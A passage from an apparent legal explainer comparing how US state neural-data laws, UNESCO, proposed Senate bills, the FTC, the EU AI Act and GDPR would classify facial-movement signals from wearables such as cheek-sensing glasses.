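| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes "downstream physical effects" of neural activity | Outside | Arguable |
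| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | Not mentioned | Outside | Outside |

Montana's law most clearly excludes cheek movements because it lists motor activity, along with pupil dilation and breathing rate, among the downstream effects it does not cover. Connecticut's law does not cover the signal either, because even a perfect recording of the facial nerve would not measure the central nervous system. But Segal and colleagues aimed a similar laser at the scalp and attributed the signal to brain activity. If they were right, Connecticut's law could cover their data, although the physics is much the same.

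Under California law, skin movement appears to be nonneural information, and anything the software works out about the nerves from it is an inference. A regulator could argue that the device was designed to measure neuromuscular activity, and that the skin is only where it takes the reading. This argument is stronger for the electrodes in Q.ai's glasses, which record the muscles' electrical activity.

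Colorado's definition covers information that a company generates by measuring nervous system activity, and it does not mention inference. It is unclear whether measuring facial skin qualifies, because skin movement is an effect of nerve activity rather than the activity itself. Some brain scanners also measure an effect, changes in blood oxygen, and few people would deny that their output is neural data. But if every effect counted, typing would count too, so a court would have to decide which effects qualify.

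Colorado's law is also unclear about when it protects neural data. It treats neural data as a kind of "biological data", which must be used or intended for identification. This could mean that neural data are protected only when a company uses or intends to use them to identify people. But the legislature may have included neural data by name so that they would always be protected. The question hardly matters for a login, because measurements of the body used to identify a person are biological data whether or not they are neural.

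These laws also differ on consent. Colorado and Connecticut generally require it before a company processes sensitive data, and Montana requires express consent. California mainly lets people limit how a company uses such data once it has collected them. Colorado's and Connecticut's general privacy laws exclude people acting as employees, so their neural-data rules would give little protection to the designer in the meeting.

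### UNESCO and the US government

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers both data from the nervous system and other data from which software could infer mental states. The second group could include cheek movements, so it matters less here whether those movements count as data from the nervous system. The recommendation warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It isn't binding, so governments would have to pass their own laws to give it force.

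The MIND Act, proposed in the US Senate in September 2025, is similarly broad. It would begin by having the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study neural data together with related signals from consumer wearables, such as heart rate variability, eye movements and facial expressions. Another Senate bill, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act of November 2025, would extend privacy rules to health data from wearables. Neither bill is known to have become law.

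The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2023 policy statement, it counted characteristic movements and gestures as biometric information. If Apple promised to delete cheek signals and then kept them, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive without deciding whether the signals were neural. There is no known federal enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 against emotion sensing in a consumer wearable.

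### Functions and legal categories

In the table below, "settled" means a function clearly falls inside the category, "arguable" means lawyers could reasonably disagree, and "outside" means the function very probably falls outside it. The Illinois column assumes the company holds the data. The Colorado column covers all data that the state's general privacy law treats as sensitive, including health data.

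| Function | EU AI Act: emotion recognition | GDPR: special category | Illinois: biometric identifier | Colorado: sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent dictation | Outside | Outside, unless the words are sensitive | Arguable | Arguable |
| Detecting an intention to speak | Arguable | Outside | Arguable | Arguable |
| Confirming the wearer's identity | Outside | Settled | Arguable | Settled |
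| Measuring pulse | Outside | Settled | Outside | Arguable |
| Showing wearers their own mood | Settled | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Scoring engagement at work | Arguable, probably banned | Arguable | Arguable | Outside |
| Detecting signs of neurological disease | Outside, but may be high-risk on other grounds | Settled | Arguable | Settled |
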